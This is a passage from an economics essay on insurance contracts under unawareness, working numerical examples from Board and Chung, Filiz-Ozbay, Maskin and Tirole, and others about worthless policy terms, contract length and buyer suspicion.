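The insurer can swap names only because the buyer responds to both versions in the same way. An owner with a phone could look up "tracheobronchitis" before signing, or read the policy to a vet. If he can find out for free how often each named disease occurs and whether it would account for his loss, he can accept an honest policy and refuse a worthless one of the same form. The rich-object assumption may still be true in that case, but it no longer prevents insurance.

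This puts him in the same position as a buyer whose contract reminds him of names he had forgotten. He can work out how likely the policy is to pay when he needs it. The insurer then chooses the sentence that best matches his loss and charges the most he would pay for it. He has to learn about only the diseases in the policy, not the hundreds missing from it. Board and Chung acknowledge that a real contract would probably mix names a reader recognises with ones he doesn't.

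The buyer may not have to learn what the diseases are. If the vet is honest, "sign" or "don't sign" is enough. A single fact about each disease might also help, such as whether any dog has ever caught it. That would protect him from buying a policy on a disease that never strikes dogs, but the insurer could then name the rarest disease that does. If that disease strikes one dog in 10,000, a policy that pays $64 is worth less than a cent on average. The policy is no longer worthless, but it gives the buyer almost no protection against a loss that has an even chance of happening.

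Advice usually costs money, so it raises the same problem as reading the fine print. In Board and Chung's equilibrium, the insurer charges the highest premium the buyer would pay, so full insurance leaves him no better off than having none. He therefore has no reason to pay to find out whether the insurer wrote the policy honestly. Paid advice can work only if the insurer leaves him some of the gain from the deal.

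The owner from the earlier example has $100 and an even chance of losing $64. Full insurance is worth $36 to him and costs $34. If the vet charges $1 to check a policy, and the insurer can write only the honest policy or a worthless one that looks the same, there is an equilibrium in which the owner consults the vet 16 times in 17 and about 98% of policies are honest. A worthless policy earns the insurer $34 the one time in 17 that he doesn't check, so it earns her $2 on average, the same as an honest policy. The few worthless policies give him just enough reason to pay the vet. His expected utility is 8.06, compared with 8 if he stays uninsured.

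So affordable advice can save the deal even if it isn't free. The owner has to check far more often than the reader of fine print in the earlier example, because a worthless policy earns the insurer much more than an honest one. If the vet charged $2, the fee would use up the owner's whole gain even when every policy was honest, and he would do better not to bother. If the insurer could worsen the policy in small steps, the owner would not pay for advice, for the same reason that buyers leave such fine print unread.

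Looking up the names also helps only if the buyer sees them in time. *Coverage Information* (2017), a law article, says that policyholders generally receive their policy only after buying or renewing cover. It also cites research by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that the vast majority of consumers do not read their contracts even when they can.

The buyer in Board and Chung's model at least reads the contract form. If a buyer knows only the premium and the promised payment, the insurer can cheat him without any empty item. She could sell him a policy that pays if "Barney catches rabies and Barney does not catch rabies", which never pays and which nobody who read it would buy. In the model, he would foresee this and refuse to pay a positive premium. Since people do buy policies they haven't seen, they must either rely on some protection that the model leaves out, such as a right to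 cancel or the insurer's need for repeat business, or trust insurers more than the model's buyer would.

Reading the policy in time may still not be enough. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz 2026) examines how accurately consumers judge their coverage from the contract language, and argues that comprehensible contracts would benefit them in practice. An owner who looks up "histiocytoma" may learn that it is a skin tumour but not how many dogs get it. He is then hardly better off as an insurance buyer, because he still can't tell a generous policy from a nearly worthless one.

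The insurer could explain the names herself. She has a good reason to if the owner is refusing to buy because he fears a trick, since he would buy an honest policy if he could recognise it. But she would describe a worthless policy in the same reassuring words, so her explanation helps only if he can check it. She may also prefer to keep him unaware. In Francetich and Schipper (2025), *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, the better-informed party to a contract may choose not to tell the other party what he is unaware of.

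## The view that unawareness leaves deals standing

People sign contracts every day without having thought of everything, so unawareness does not always block a deal. But a signed contract may not be good for both sides. The buyer may have learned what he needed from reading it. If he never suspected that anything was missing, though, the contract can leave him worse off than no contract.

### When reading is enough

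Suppose a man knows what a burst pipe is but doesn't think of one while shopping for home insurance. When he reads "burst pipe" in the policy, he remembers. Board and Chung call this the slip-the-mind case and find that it has the same outcome as full awareness.

To judge the policy, the buyer needs to know how often it would pay when he has a loss and how often it would pay when he has none. These events mention only his income and the items named in the contract, so he is aware of all of them once he has read it. Suppose again that he has $100, an even chance of losing $64 and square-root utility, and that the probabilities are as follows:

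| | Policy pays | Policy doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| He has a loss | 40% | 10% |
| He has no loss | 10% | 40% |

If the policy pays $64, it is worth at most $31.29 to him and costs the insurer $32 on average, so she can't sell it at a profit. If it pays $40, it is worth about $21 to him and costs her $20. If she finds words that match his loss exactly, he will pay $36 for a policy that costs her $32. So she has good reason to look for the closest match the vocabulary allows.

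The buyer and insurer still make the deal, but the insurer gets all of the gain, as she would if the buyer had been aware of every possibility. The remedy also works only for buyers who read the policy. *Coverage Information*, a law article, cites research that found the vast majority of consumers don't read their contracts.

Board and Chung say they assume that his estimate of the loss stays the same when he reads the contract. They defend this by noting that a person can already believe he has overlooked something, so an example of it needn't surprise him. They also accept that a full theory of insurance would have to explain how new names affect people's beliefs.

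The assumption matters because a list of dangers can make a loss seem more likely. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, gives the example of a home owner who thinks a "calamity" less likely than a "fire, explosion, earthquake, lightning, theft, storm or flood", because the general word does not bring all of these to mind. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of a loss at 25 per cent before reading the list. He would pay only $19 for full insurance, which is too little for the insurer. If the list raises his estimate to the true 50 per cent, he will pay up to $36, and the deal becomes possible. But if the list raises his estimate too far, to 75 per cent, he will pay up to $51. Paying that much would leave him with $49 and a utility of 7, while his expected utility without insurance, at the true 50 per cent, is 8.

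### The buyer who suspects nothing

Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, studies an insurance buyer who thinks he knows every possible kind of damage and that the insurer knows the same ones. The insurer actually knows of more and chooses which to mention. Once she names one, he understands it and takes it into account, but the others never occur to him.

The contract doesn't include the probability of a new kind of damage. Even if it did, the buyer would have no reason to believe the figure, since the insurer need not tell the truth. He has to form his own belief, and Filiz-Ozbay puts three conditions on it. He must think the insurer at least breaks even on her offer. He must give every damage he now has in mind some chance of happening. And the damages he already knew about must keep their relative odds.

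In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, the buyer owns something worth $1,000. It has a 99 per cent chance of suffering $100 of damage and a 1 per cent chance of suffering $900. The buyer is aware only of the $100 damage, so he believes it is certain. The table shows some possible outcomes. Its last column uses the true probabilities and square-root utility.

| Contract | Premium | Insurer's average profit | Buyer's true expected utility |
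|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | 29.80 |
| Covers only the $100 damage | $100 | $1 | 29.70 |
| Covers both, sold by a single insurer to a frightened buyer | $895.96 | $787.96 | 10.20 |
| Covers both, sold by competing insurers | $108 | $0 | 29.87 |

The buyer accepts the $100 policy because he thinks he is exchanging a certain $100 for a certain $100. If the $900 damage occurs, he gets no payment and has nothing left. Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium of this kind, in which the insurer mentions nothing new.

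The $895.96 contract covers everything but is much worse for him. He reads about the $900 damage and concludes that it is 99 per cent likely. The high premium fits this belief, because the insurer would barely break even if it were true. So a complete contract can do more harm than one with a gap if the buyer learns what might happen but not how likely it is.

A more thoughtful buyer would ask why the insurer told him about the $900 damage. By his figures, she expects to make $3.96 from the contract. She could have expected to make $99 by saying nothing and selling him the $100 policy, since he now believes that policy would pay out only one time in 100. Her offer makes no sense if his belief is right. Filiz-Ozbay therefore calls an equilibrium consistent only if the buyer, given what he now believes, can see the contract as the insurer's best choice among the contracts he can think of.

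This test rules out the overpriced contract but never silence, because a buyer who has learned nothing new has no reason to wonder what the insurer left out. In some cases only incomplete contracts pass the test. Suppose the buyer's property is worth $10 and suffers $8.79 of damage with 1 per cent probability and $9 otherwise, but he has only the $8.79 damage in mind. He will pay $8.79 for a policy that pays out one time in 100, and the insurer keeps about $8.70 on average. He would buy a policy covering both damages only if he thought the $9 damage likely enough, but then he couldn't explain why the insurer had mentioned it.

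Filiz-Ozbay has to assume that no payment exceeds the damage, since otherwise the insurer's profit would have no limit. The insurer could add $1,000 to the premium and $1,000 to the payment for every damage the buyer knows about. The buyer would expect to get the extra $1,000 back for certain, but the insurer would keep it whenever some other damage occurred. A clause excluding "anything not specified here" wouldn't alert him, because he thinks the contract already specifies everything. A buyer who knew there might be damages he hadn't thought of might well take the clause as a warning.

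Competition can protect even a buyer who suspects nothing. Suppose several insurers know about the $900 damage but none mentions it. They will bid the price of the $100 policy down to $99, where they break even. One of them can then do better by revealing the $900 damage and offering to cover both. The buyer can infer from the other insurers' $99 price that the $900 damage has at least a 1 per cent chance, because they would lose money if the $100 damage happened more than 99 times in 100. With that belief, he will pay up to $111.96 for cover that costs the insurer $108 on average.

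Filiz-Ozbay shows that if some hidden damage is at least as bad for the buyer as facing the known damages uninsured, competing insurers mention something new in every symmetric equilibrium (one in which they all make the same offer). When the hidden damages are milder, insurers may leave them out. There is always an equilibrium in which they all offer complete cover and break even, as in the table's last row.

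Filiz-Ozbay's buyer accepts some contract in every equilibrium, but that contract may leave him worse off than no contract would. So an unsuspecting buyer risks being exploited, while a suspicious one risks a blocked deal. Suspicion hurts Board and Chung's buyer because he stays ignorant after reading the contract, whereas Filiz-Ozbay's buyer understands each new word.

### Agreeing on payoffs instead of events

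Two parties may also want to set the terms of a trade before either can describe what they will be trading. The people in *Unforeseen Contingencies* are in a similar position, because they can compute their expected payoffs but can't describe the events those payoffs depend on.

Maskin and Tirole argue that unawareness need not hurt the parties to a contract. The parties care about events only because of what they gain or lose from them, so they can write the contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details later. For example, before they know what the good will be, they could agree to trade whichever good turns out to be worth $50 to the customer and to cost the producer $30, at a price of $40.

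The difficulty is that a court can't see what a good is worth to the customer or what it costs to make. The parties will both know these figures by the time they trade, but each may gain by lying about them. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a procedure that makes honesty pay. With numbers added, it works like this:

1. The customer reports the good's value and the producer reports its cost. The price is the sum of the two reports minus $40, so honest reports of $50 and $30 give a price of $40. The customer is tempted to report a value of $30, which would cut the price to $20.
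2. The producer may challenge his report. He must then pay her a fine of $100 and choose between no trade and buying the good for $40.
3. If the good were really worth $30 to him, he would choose no trade. Since it is worth $50, he buys it, which proves that he lied. The producer keeps the fine.
4. If he chooses no trade, the challenge has failed and the producer must pay a fine of $200. She therefore challenges only when she knows he has lied.

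The customer can challenge the producer's report of her cost in the same way. Both then do best to tell the truth.

The price rule also solves the hold-up problem, in which people invest too little because they must share the benefit. Each extra dollar of value raises the price by a dollar, so a producer who pays to improve the good gets the whole benefit. If the customer finds a way to make production a dollar cheaper, the price falls by a dollar and he gets the whole saving. The contract can benefit both sides, and the number subtracted from the price determines how they split the gain.

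The main objection is that the parties may not stick to the procedure. The producer's $200 fine has to go to an outsider, because if it went to the customer, he would make even a justified challenge fail. But just before she pays, both would be better off if they tore up the contract and shared the $200. If the customer expects a large enough share, he can lie about the value, choose no trade when she challenges him, and profit from his share. Segal's earlier result that advance contracts become useless as the number of goods grows relies on this kind of renegotiation. So does the model in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999), which was developed partly in reply to Maskin and Tirole.

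Maskin responds by replacing the $200 fine with a coin toss between the two parties. Suppose the producer has $100 and square-root utility, and after a failed challenge she wins or loses $100 on the toss. This is as bad for her as losing $50 for certain, but the customer gains nothing on average, so he has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. The toss happens as soon as he chooses, so there is no time to renegotiate afterwards. Maskin argues that renegotiating beforehand doesn't undo the threat either, as long as the stakes are high enough.

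The coin toss works only for people who dislike risk. A large firm might hardly mind it, and a poor person might be unable to pay if she lost. Maskin and Tirole also argue that determined parties could find ways to bind themselves not to renegotiate, which would make the toss unnecessary.

A more basic doubt is whether people who can't imagine an event can put a probability on what it will cost them. Tirole himself raises this doubt in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), in a passage that Filiz-Ozbay quotes. He asks how the parties could form such probabilities and agree on them, and he expects that one party will usually know more than the other. Maskin also concedes that expecting people to forecast their payoffs may be asking too much.

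The pet owner in Board and Chung's model has the right probabilities, but he can't make a contract on payoffs because the rules forbid mentioning his income. If that rule existed only because courts can't see his income, a reporting procedure might help, as long as the insurer could see it. If the rule exists to keep him working, the procedure would not help, because honest reports of his income would not make him work harder.

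### Wanting something one can't name

A contract on payoffs lets the parties postpone a description until they know more. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) look at buyers who need the description when they sign but don't have the words for it.

In their example, a buyer is considering a computer that may have two properties, P and Q. He wants it only if it has Q, but he doesn't know whether it does. If he is aware of Q, the contract can say that the sale goes ahead only if the computer has Q. If neither he nor the seller is aware of Q, they can't write that contract.

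They may still be able to use a word that they only partly understand. Suppose both have heard of quantum computers, and the buyer knows that some property he can't name makes them worth having. He is also unsure what the term means. He considers three states possible:

| State | Properties of the computer | Meaning of "quantum computer" | Is it one? | Does he want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | has both P and Q | yes | yes |
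| 2 | P only | has both P and Q | no | no |
| 3 | neither | has neither P nor Q | yes | no |

If he asked only for a quantum computer, then in state 3 he would get one he didn't want. But he is aware of P, so he can ask for a quantum computer that has P. This contract gives him the computer only in state 1, as if he had been able to ask for Q.

Halpern and Piermont prove a general version of this. If two people are aware of the same things, and each values goods only for properties and concepts he is aware of, they can write a contract that both accept and that leaves no gain from trade unused. The condition on values matters because a buyer who cares about a difference he can't express even indirectly can't put it in the contract.

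The two people must also be aware of the same things. Suppose Ann and Bob are thinking of swapping objects. Ann wants to keep hers if it has P, and Bob wants to keep his if it has Q. Otherwise, they would both like to swap. Under the right contract, they swap if Ann's object lacks P and Bob's lacks Q. But Ann has never heard of Q and Bob has never heard of P, so neither can propose it.

In this example, unawareness blocks a good trade even though nobody fears a trick and each person is unaware of only one property. This counts against the idea that trade fails only when there are very many unforeseen possibilities. But Ann and Bob could easily remove the obstacle by talking. If Ann said she would swap only if her object lacked P, Bob would learn about P and could add his own condition about Q. The example leaves out this kind of conversation, and Halpern and Piermont say they hope to study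 in later work how people write contracts together.

A seller who understands the difference could also explain it to the buyer. If the buyer knows the seller understands it, he can refuse to buy until she explains. If he doesn't know what she is aware of, he learns little from her silence, because she may have nothing to explain. She can then keep quiet, and he can't write a contract that protects him.

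## How many worthless terms there are, and how many a contract can name

A buyer who understands none of the names in a policy can still count them. This gives him some protection, because an insurer needs enough worthless items to fill a worthless policy. A set of real items big enough to make a policy with three names worthless may be too small to do the same to one with thirty. The examples and short proofs that follow use Board and Chung's insurance game but are not theirs, because they do not compare the number of real items with the number of names in a policy.

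### Naming more items than the insurer has empty ones

Suppose one real item triggers payment exactly when the buyer has his loss, and k other real items are empty. The policy names n different items and pays if at least one of them triggers.

If n is k or less, the insurer can fill every blank with an empty item, and the policy never pays. If n is k + 1, she has to name every real item, because there are only k + 1 of them. That includes the live one, so the policy pays exactly when the loss occurs.

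The earlier pet owner has $100 and an even chance of losing $64. If there is one empty disease, a policy that names one disease is worthless to him, but one that names two insures him in full. If there are a million empty diseases, he needs a policy that names 1,000,001. He doesn't have to understand any of the names or trust the insurer, because slipping an invented disease into the list would only oblige her to pay every time.

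Changing the wording can't reduce the number of names the policy needs. When the owner has no loss, none of the real items triggers, so whether the policy pays depends on its form, not on which real items it names. If it pays without a loss, he gets money when he doesn't need it, and at best he gets the same sum in every state. If it doesn't, the insurer can fill up to k blanks with empty items. These don't trigger when the loss occurs either, so the policy still pays nothing.

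Counting names works only if different names stand for different items. "Kennel cough" and "infectious tracheobronchitis" are two names for one disease, and an insurer could fill two lines of a policy with them. Board and Chung rule this out by treating each item and its name as the same thing. If every disease had two names, the owner would need a list of 2k + 1 names instead of k + 1.

How the contract joins the names also matters. Suppose a policy names ten diseases, and all the live ones strike together when the owner suffers his loss. The table shows how many empty diseases the insurer needs to make each form of the policy worthless.

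| The policy pays if Barney catches | Empty diseases needed |
|---|---|
| at least one of the ten | 10 |
| at least two of the ten | 9 |
| at least five of the ten | 6 |
| all ten | 1 |

A long list joined by "and" is therefore no safer than a single name. It may be less safe, because two live diseases that never strike in the same year would make the list worthless even if no disease on it is empty.

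### Lists that cover only part of the loss

When several items can cause a loss, a list can be long enough to include some of them but not all. Suppose there are 100 real diseases, of which 90 never strike dogs. Each of the other ten strikes 2 dogs in 100, and no dog catches more than one. The owner again has $100 and pays $64 for treatment if his dog falls ill. The probability of illness is now 20 per cent.

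The insurer names as few of the ten live diseases as the length of the list allows. The table shows what the owner, who has square-root utility, would pay for a policy that pays $64 if his dog catches a listed disease.

| Diseases named | Live ones among them | Most he would pay | Average cost to the insurer | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 91 | 1 | $1.42 | $1.28 | $0.14 |
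| 95 | 5 | $7.32 | $6.40 | $0.92 |
| 100 | 10 | $15.36 | $12.80 | $2.56 |

A random list of 90 names would include nine of the ten live diseases on average and be nearly as good as the complete list. The insurer's list of 90 includes none of them, so these first 90 names are worth nothing to the owner, though he would have no policy without them.

The last five names add $1.64 to the gain, while the five before them add only 92 cents, because an incomplete policy can leave the owner worse off than having no policy. If he pays $7.32 for the policy that names 95 diseases and his dog catches one of the five missing ones, he ends up with $28.68 instead of $36.

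Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, studies this problem in policies that poor farmers can buy against bad weather. These policies pay according to a measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station, rather than the farmer's own harvest. If insects destroy her crop in a year of good rain, she loses both the crop and the premium. Clarke shows that someone who cares only about the worst outcome would not buy this insurance at any positive price. By the same reasoning, such a person would buy the complete list of diseases at any price below $64, but would refuse a list of 99 even at a dollar.

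Earlier researchers were puzzled that few farmers bought rainfall insurance and that the most cautious farmers seemed to buy least. In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10 per cent of households in the study areas bought a policy, though most named rainfall as their greatest risk. Clarke argues that refusing may have been sensible. In his numerical example based on maize, no risk-averse farmer should buy a policy priced at more than 1.75 times its average payout, and the unsubsidised Indian policies for which figures existed all cost at least that much. The farmers already knew about the risk from rainfall, so their refusals are not evidence about unawareness, but they do show that people may turn down a policy that pays out fairly often if it might not pay out when they need it.

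Long lists also cost money to write. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) assumes that a contract's cost is proportional to its amount of detail. If each disease costs a cent to add, the complete list costs $1 and still leaves a gain of $1.56, but the list of 95 costs more than it is worth. If each disease costs 3 cents, no list is worth writing. The owner then goes uninsured because the 90 empty diseases make an honest policy too long, even though the insurer could not make the complete list worthless.

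Many policies list what they exclude instead of what they cover. Excluding five of the 100 diseases is the same as naming the other 95 as covered. The insurer would exclude five of the ten live diseases, which could halve the owner's chance of being paid. Ten exclusions would make the policy worthless. A buyer who can't understand the names should therefore want a long list of covered diseases or a short list of exclusions.

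### Contracts that can name everything

Board and Chung's contract language allows sentences of any finite length, so a contract can name all the real items if they are finite in number, however many there are. When exactly N items are real, the form "at least one of these N items triggers" can be filled in only one way, apart from the order of the names. The insurer therefore has no other items to swap in. If at least one item triggers in some states but not in all, this contract pays sometimes and has no worthless version, so the rich-object assumption is false.

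Such a contract has the same effect as one that says "any disease", a phrase the contract language lacks. Board and Chung conjecture that adding such phrases would make no difference. This is easy to accept when the set of real items is finite and fixed, because "any disease" is then just shorthand for the complete list.

The assumption can fail for a complete list of diseases even if at least one of them occurs in every state. Suppose there are three real diseases, b, c and e. Every year Barney catches either b or c, but not both, and he never catches e. A policy covering all three pays every year, so it is useless as insurance. A policy with three blanks could instead pay *unless* Barney catches the disease in the first blank and neither of the other two. If the insurer writes b in the first blank, the policy pays in the years when he catches c. To make it worthless, she would have to fill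 the first blank with a disease he catches every year, and there is none.

The same method works for any finite set of real items. The contract names all of them and pays unless they trigger in exactly the pattern found in one chosen state. A version of this contract could be worthless only if that pattern occurred in every state, which is impossible if any item triggers in some states but not others. So if the wording is clear and can be any length, the rich-object assumption can hold for a finite set only when each item triggers in every state or in none. No contract could then insure anybody, whatever the buyer was aware of.

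The assumption therefore holds only if there is an endless supply of real items, a limit on the length of contracts, or unclear wording. Board and Chung give an example in which it holds with only two items, and that example depends on a disagreement about what the contract's words mean.

In practice, the limit on length is probably the most important of the three. A veterinary textbook lists a finite number of diseases, but nobody writes a policy with terms for every possible combination of hundreds of diseases. The complete list is also of little use to an owner who doesn't know how many names it would have to include.

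### A blocked deal without a worthless contract

The insurer can spoil a deal if she has a cheaper policy that pays at the wrong time, even if that policy isn't worthless.

Suppose there are two states, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The buyer has $36 in state 1, where he suffers his loss, and $100 in state 2. Apart from his income, the only real items are b, which triggers in state 1, and c, which triggers in state 2, so neither is empty. With square-root utility, he would pay up to $42.24 for full insurance, which costs the insurer $38.40 on average, so together they can gain $3.84.

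If he understood the names, they would agree on a policy that pays $64 when b triggers. But he can't tell this policy from one that names c.

| Item named | When the policy pays $64 | Average cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| b | when he has the loss | $38.40 |
| c | when he doesn't | $25.60 |

The insurer saves $12.80 by naming c, so the buyer has to assume that any such policy names c. That policy is worse for him than no insurance. Even if the insurer charged only the $25.60 it costs her, he would have $10.40 in the bad state and $138.40 in the good one, for an expected utility of 6.64, compared with 7.60 uninsured.

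More elaborate wording doesn't help. Swapping b and c throughout any contract gives another contract of the same form, which pays in state 1 if the original paid in state 2, and vice versa. For example, "b triggers and c does not" pays only in state 1, and "c triggers and b does not" pays only in state 2. Contracts in which b and c play the same role, such as "b or c triggers" and "b and c both trigger", pay in both states or in neither. Adding invented names doesn't change this, because the insurer can prove nothing about them in either state.

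Every contract that pays only when the buyer has the loss has a cheaper version that pays only when he doesn't. He therefore gets no insurance in any equilibrium. The deal is blocked even though the rich-object assumption is false, because the form "___ triggers" has no worthless version.

Board and Chung's theorem still holds here, since its conclusion is only that *some* loss is insurable. If the buyer suffered his loss in state 2 instead, the insurer would name c for her own reasons, and he could safely pay up to $29.44 for full insurance that costs her $25.60. With the same two items and the same vocabulary, he can insure against the less likely loss but not the more likely one.

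If the two states were equally likely, the deal would be possible but not guaranteed, as in the earlier example where both names cost the insurer the same. Strictly speaking, the deal fails as soon as the loss is more likely than not, but at 51 per cent the insurer would save only $1.28 by naming c. She probably wouldn't do it if disappointed customers cost her a few dollars in lost business. Naming an empty item would save her the whole $32.64, so fear for her reputation would have to be much stronger to stop her.

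The contract could also include a word that tells the two items apart. Suppose b is a skin disease and c is not, and the buyer knows that the only skin disease strikes exactly when he has his loss. Suppose also that the policy pays if "Barney catches ___, *or* ___ is not a skin disease". If the insurer names c, she has to pay in every state. If she names b, she can prove that it is a skin disease and has to pay only when Barney catches it. She therefore names b, and the buyer has full insurance without knowing what b is. It may seem more natural to write "Barney catches ___, *and* ___ is a skin disease", but that makes matters worse, because the insurer can name c and never pay.

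People may avoid a contract for a similar reason even when they know exactly what it refers to. In Hartman-Glaser and Hebert (2020), *The Insurance Is the Lemon*, a borrower and a lender could share risk by tying repayments to an index. The lender knows how well the index tracks the risk that worries the borrower, but the borrower doesn't. The lender also dislikes risk and charges for taking it on, so the borrower may pay for protection that a poor index doesn't provide. Under certain conditions, the borrower chooses a loan with no index. In both this model and Board and Chung's, a contract can transfer money without insuring anyone, but here the lender has better information about one known index, whereas Board and Chung's insurer chooses among names that the buyer can't tell apart.

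### Insurance that pays too often

A buyer who can't get full insurance may still be able to buy less exact cover. Suppose there are three states with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The buyer has an income of $1 but loses all of it in state 1. Item b triggers in state 1, item c triggers in state 2, and item e is empty.

As in the example with two states, the insurer can swap b and c. A contract that pays only in state 1 costs her 35 cents per dollar of payout, while the swapped version pays only in state 2 and costs her 30. So the buyer can't get full insurance in any equilibrium. But the swap doesn't affect a contract that covers both items. The table shows what she would write if the policy paid $1 when at least one named item triggered.

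| Number of names | What the insurer names | When the policy pays | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | never | $0 |
| 2 | c and e | state 2 | $0.30 |
| 3 | b, c and e | states 1 and 2 | $0.65 |

The policies with one and two names are no use to him. The policy with three names always pays when he has a loss, but it also pays in state 2, where he has none. At a premium g, he ends up with 1 − g in states 1 and 3, and 2 − g in state 2. Without insurance his expected utility is 0.65, so he will accept if

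0.70√(1 − g) + 0.30√(2 − g) ≥ 0.65.

The highest premium that satisfies this is about 79 cents. The policy costs the insurer 65 cents on average, which leaves her about 14 cents of profit.

She can do slightly better by paying out less. If the policy pays 85 cents instead of $1, he will pay about 70 cents for it, and her profit rises from 14.1 to 14.6 cents. A smaller payment leaves some of his loss uncovered, but it wastes less money on state 2.

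With full awareness, the two would write a contract on b alone. He would pay nearly 58 cents, it would cost her 35, and the gain would be almost 23 cents. So they still get nearly two-thirds of the possible gain when he is unaware, even though the vocabulary contains an empty item and the insurer would cheat him on any policy that matched his loss exactly.

### Blocking one deal and blocking all insurance

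These examples suggest a test for whether a buyer can fully insure a particular loss. Each contract form has a version that costs the insurer least. If one of these cheapest versions pays in exactly the states where the buyer has his loss, he can get full insurance in some equilibrium, because the argument that proves the second half of Board and Chung's theorem applies directly. If none does, every policy that matches his loss has a cheaper version that looks the same to him. The insurer would write the cheaper version, so the buyer can't get full insurance.

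Partial insurance requires only that, for some form, the buyer is more likely to have a loss when the cheapest version pays than he is overall. Clarke imposes the same condition on weather policies and finds that a risk-averse person then wants at least some cover at a price equal to the average payout. Since he would pay a little more than that price for a small policy, the insurer can sell him one at a profit. If a loss is no more likely when the policy pays, the payments don't offset his risk, and he will refuse any premium that covers their cost.

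In the example with three items, the overall chance of a loss is 35 per cent, but it rises to 54 per cent when the policy with three names pays. In the example with two states, the overall chance is 60 per cent, but it falls to zero when the insurer's preferred policy pays, so that buyer can't get even partial insurance.

The rich-object assumption blocks all insurance, so it is sufficient to block any given deal. It isn't necessary, because one buyer's deal can also fail when the cheapest version of each form does pay, but at times that don't suit him.

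The distinction affects how to help the buyer. If a regulator banned empty diseases from policies, the owner who faced one live disease and a million empty ones would need a policy that named one disease instead of 1,000,001. The same ban would not help the buyer in the two-state example, because neither of his two items is empty. He needs a policy whose wording makes it expensive for the insurer to name c.

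## When the buyer does not know how many worthless terms there are

A buyer can protect himself by counting the terms in a policy if he knows how many worthless ones the insurer has. Board and Chung assume he knows this, which is unrealistic but simplifies their analysis. They remark that a buyer who believes he is unaware of only a few things will worry less about tricks, but they don't work out what happens when he is unsure how many worthless terms there are.

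### A small chance of an empty item

This example uses their insurance game with different numbers. The buyer has $2, but in one state out of three he suffers a loss that leaves him with $1. Two real diseases, b and c, each strike exactly when he has the loss. With probability p there is also a third real disease, e, which never strikes. The insurer knows whether e exists, but the buyer knows only the probability p.

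Suppose a policy names one disease and pays $1 if it strikes. An insurer who can name only b or c will pay out 33.3 cents on average, so she needs a premium of at least that much. She is the honest insurer in this example, but only because she cannot cheat. An insurer who can also name e will do so and never have to pay.

If the buyer accepts a premium g, he ends up with 2 − g unless he has the loss and the policy is worthless, which happens with probability p/3. He therefore accepts if

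(1 − p/3)·U(2 − g) + (p/3)·U(1 − g) ≥ (2/3)·U(2) + (1/3)·U(1).

With square-root utility and a premium of 33.3 cents, an honest policy gives the buyer a utility of 1.291, compared with 1.276 on average without insurance and 1.133 on average with a worthless policy. He could gain 0.015 or lose 0.143, so he accepts only if p is at most about 0.09. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 0.16. The table shows the most he would pay if both kinds of insurer offered the policy.

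| Chance that e exists | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.1 cents | 41.3 cents |
| 0.05 | 35.1 cents | 38.7 cents |
| 0.10 | 33.1 cents | 36.2 cents |
| 0.20 | 29.1 cents | 31.4 cents |
| 0.50 | 17.8 cents | 18.6 cents |

The price falls gradually, but trade stops abruptly once the price is too low for the honest insurer to break even. Suppose p is 0.20 and the buyer has square-root utility. At 29.1 cents the honest insurer would lose 4.2 cents on average, so she doesn't offer the policy. Only an insurer with e would still sell at that price. The buyer can work out that any policy on offer is therefore worthless, so he won't pay anything for it. Changing the premium or payment wouldn't help the honest insurer, because an insurer with e could copy any such offer and earn more from it.

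If p is below the limit, the two can still make a deal. When p is 0.05, for example, the honest insurer can charge up to 35.1 cents and make a profit of 1.8 cents, compared with 3.8 cents if the buyer had no doubts. The deal is still not guaranteed, because the buyer may take an unexpected offer as a sign that e exists.

A buyer who is a little more suspicious may still accept a smaller policy, because the first few cents of cover are the most valuable to him and he loses a smaller premium if the policy turns out to be worthless. If p is 0.15, a policy that pays 30 cents for a premium of 10 cents still makes him slightly better off. With square-root utility, some cover of this kind is possible as long as p is below about 0.195. With logarithmic utility, the limit is one third.

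The logarithmic buyer tolerates more suspicion because he dislikes risk more and so values insurance more. But greater risk aversion raises the limit only up to a point. Both buyers' utility functions belong to the standard family with constant relative risk aversion. Within that family, the limit for full insurance at 33.3 cents never exceeds about 0.23, and it falls back towards zero for extremely cautious buyers. If the policy is worthless and the loss occurs, the buyer has 67 cents instead of $1, and an extremely cautious buyer cares almost entirely about avoiding that outcome.

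Economists call this kind of failure adverse selection. Board and Chung's model excludes it, but it arises when the insurer knows how many real items there are and the buyer does not. In ordinary insurance markets, the insurer worries that her customers are worse risks than they appear, whereas here the customer worries about what the insurer could write into the policy.

The example also shows that a deal can fail even when there is no empty item, because the buyer cannot rule one out. At p = 0.20, four out of five insurers have no empty disease, yet none of them can sell the square-root buyer a policy that names one disease.

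### Naming more diseases

If there is at most one empty disease, the problem is solved by a policy that must name two different diseases and pays when at least one of them strikes. The honest insurer names b and c. An insurer with the empty disease e can name it only once, so she has to add b or c, and her policy, like the honest insurer's, pays exactly when the buyer has his loss. He can safely pay up to 37.1 cents, whatever the value of p.

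More generally, the buyer needs a list long enough to make a worthless policy unlikely. Suppose he thinks the probability of at least one empty disease is 0.5, of at least two 0.25, of at least three 0.125, and so on. A policy with three names is then worthless with probability 0.125, which is low enough for the logarithmic buyer but not for the square-root buyer. A fourth name reduces the probability to 0.0625, and both will accept a premium of 33.3 cents.

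The buyer doesn't have to know how many empty diseases there are. If he is sure that the number is finite, a long enough list will reassure him, though it may be too long to write. For example, if he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that there are no empty diseases and a 20 per cent chance that there are a million, a list of two names is no better than a list of one, and he needs 1,000,001 names.

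The insurer also needs enough real diseases to complete the list. If b were the only one, she could fill a second blank only with an invented name, and she would have to pay in every state.

### Giving the unknown a probability and a value

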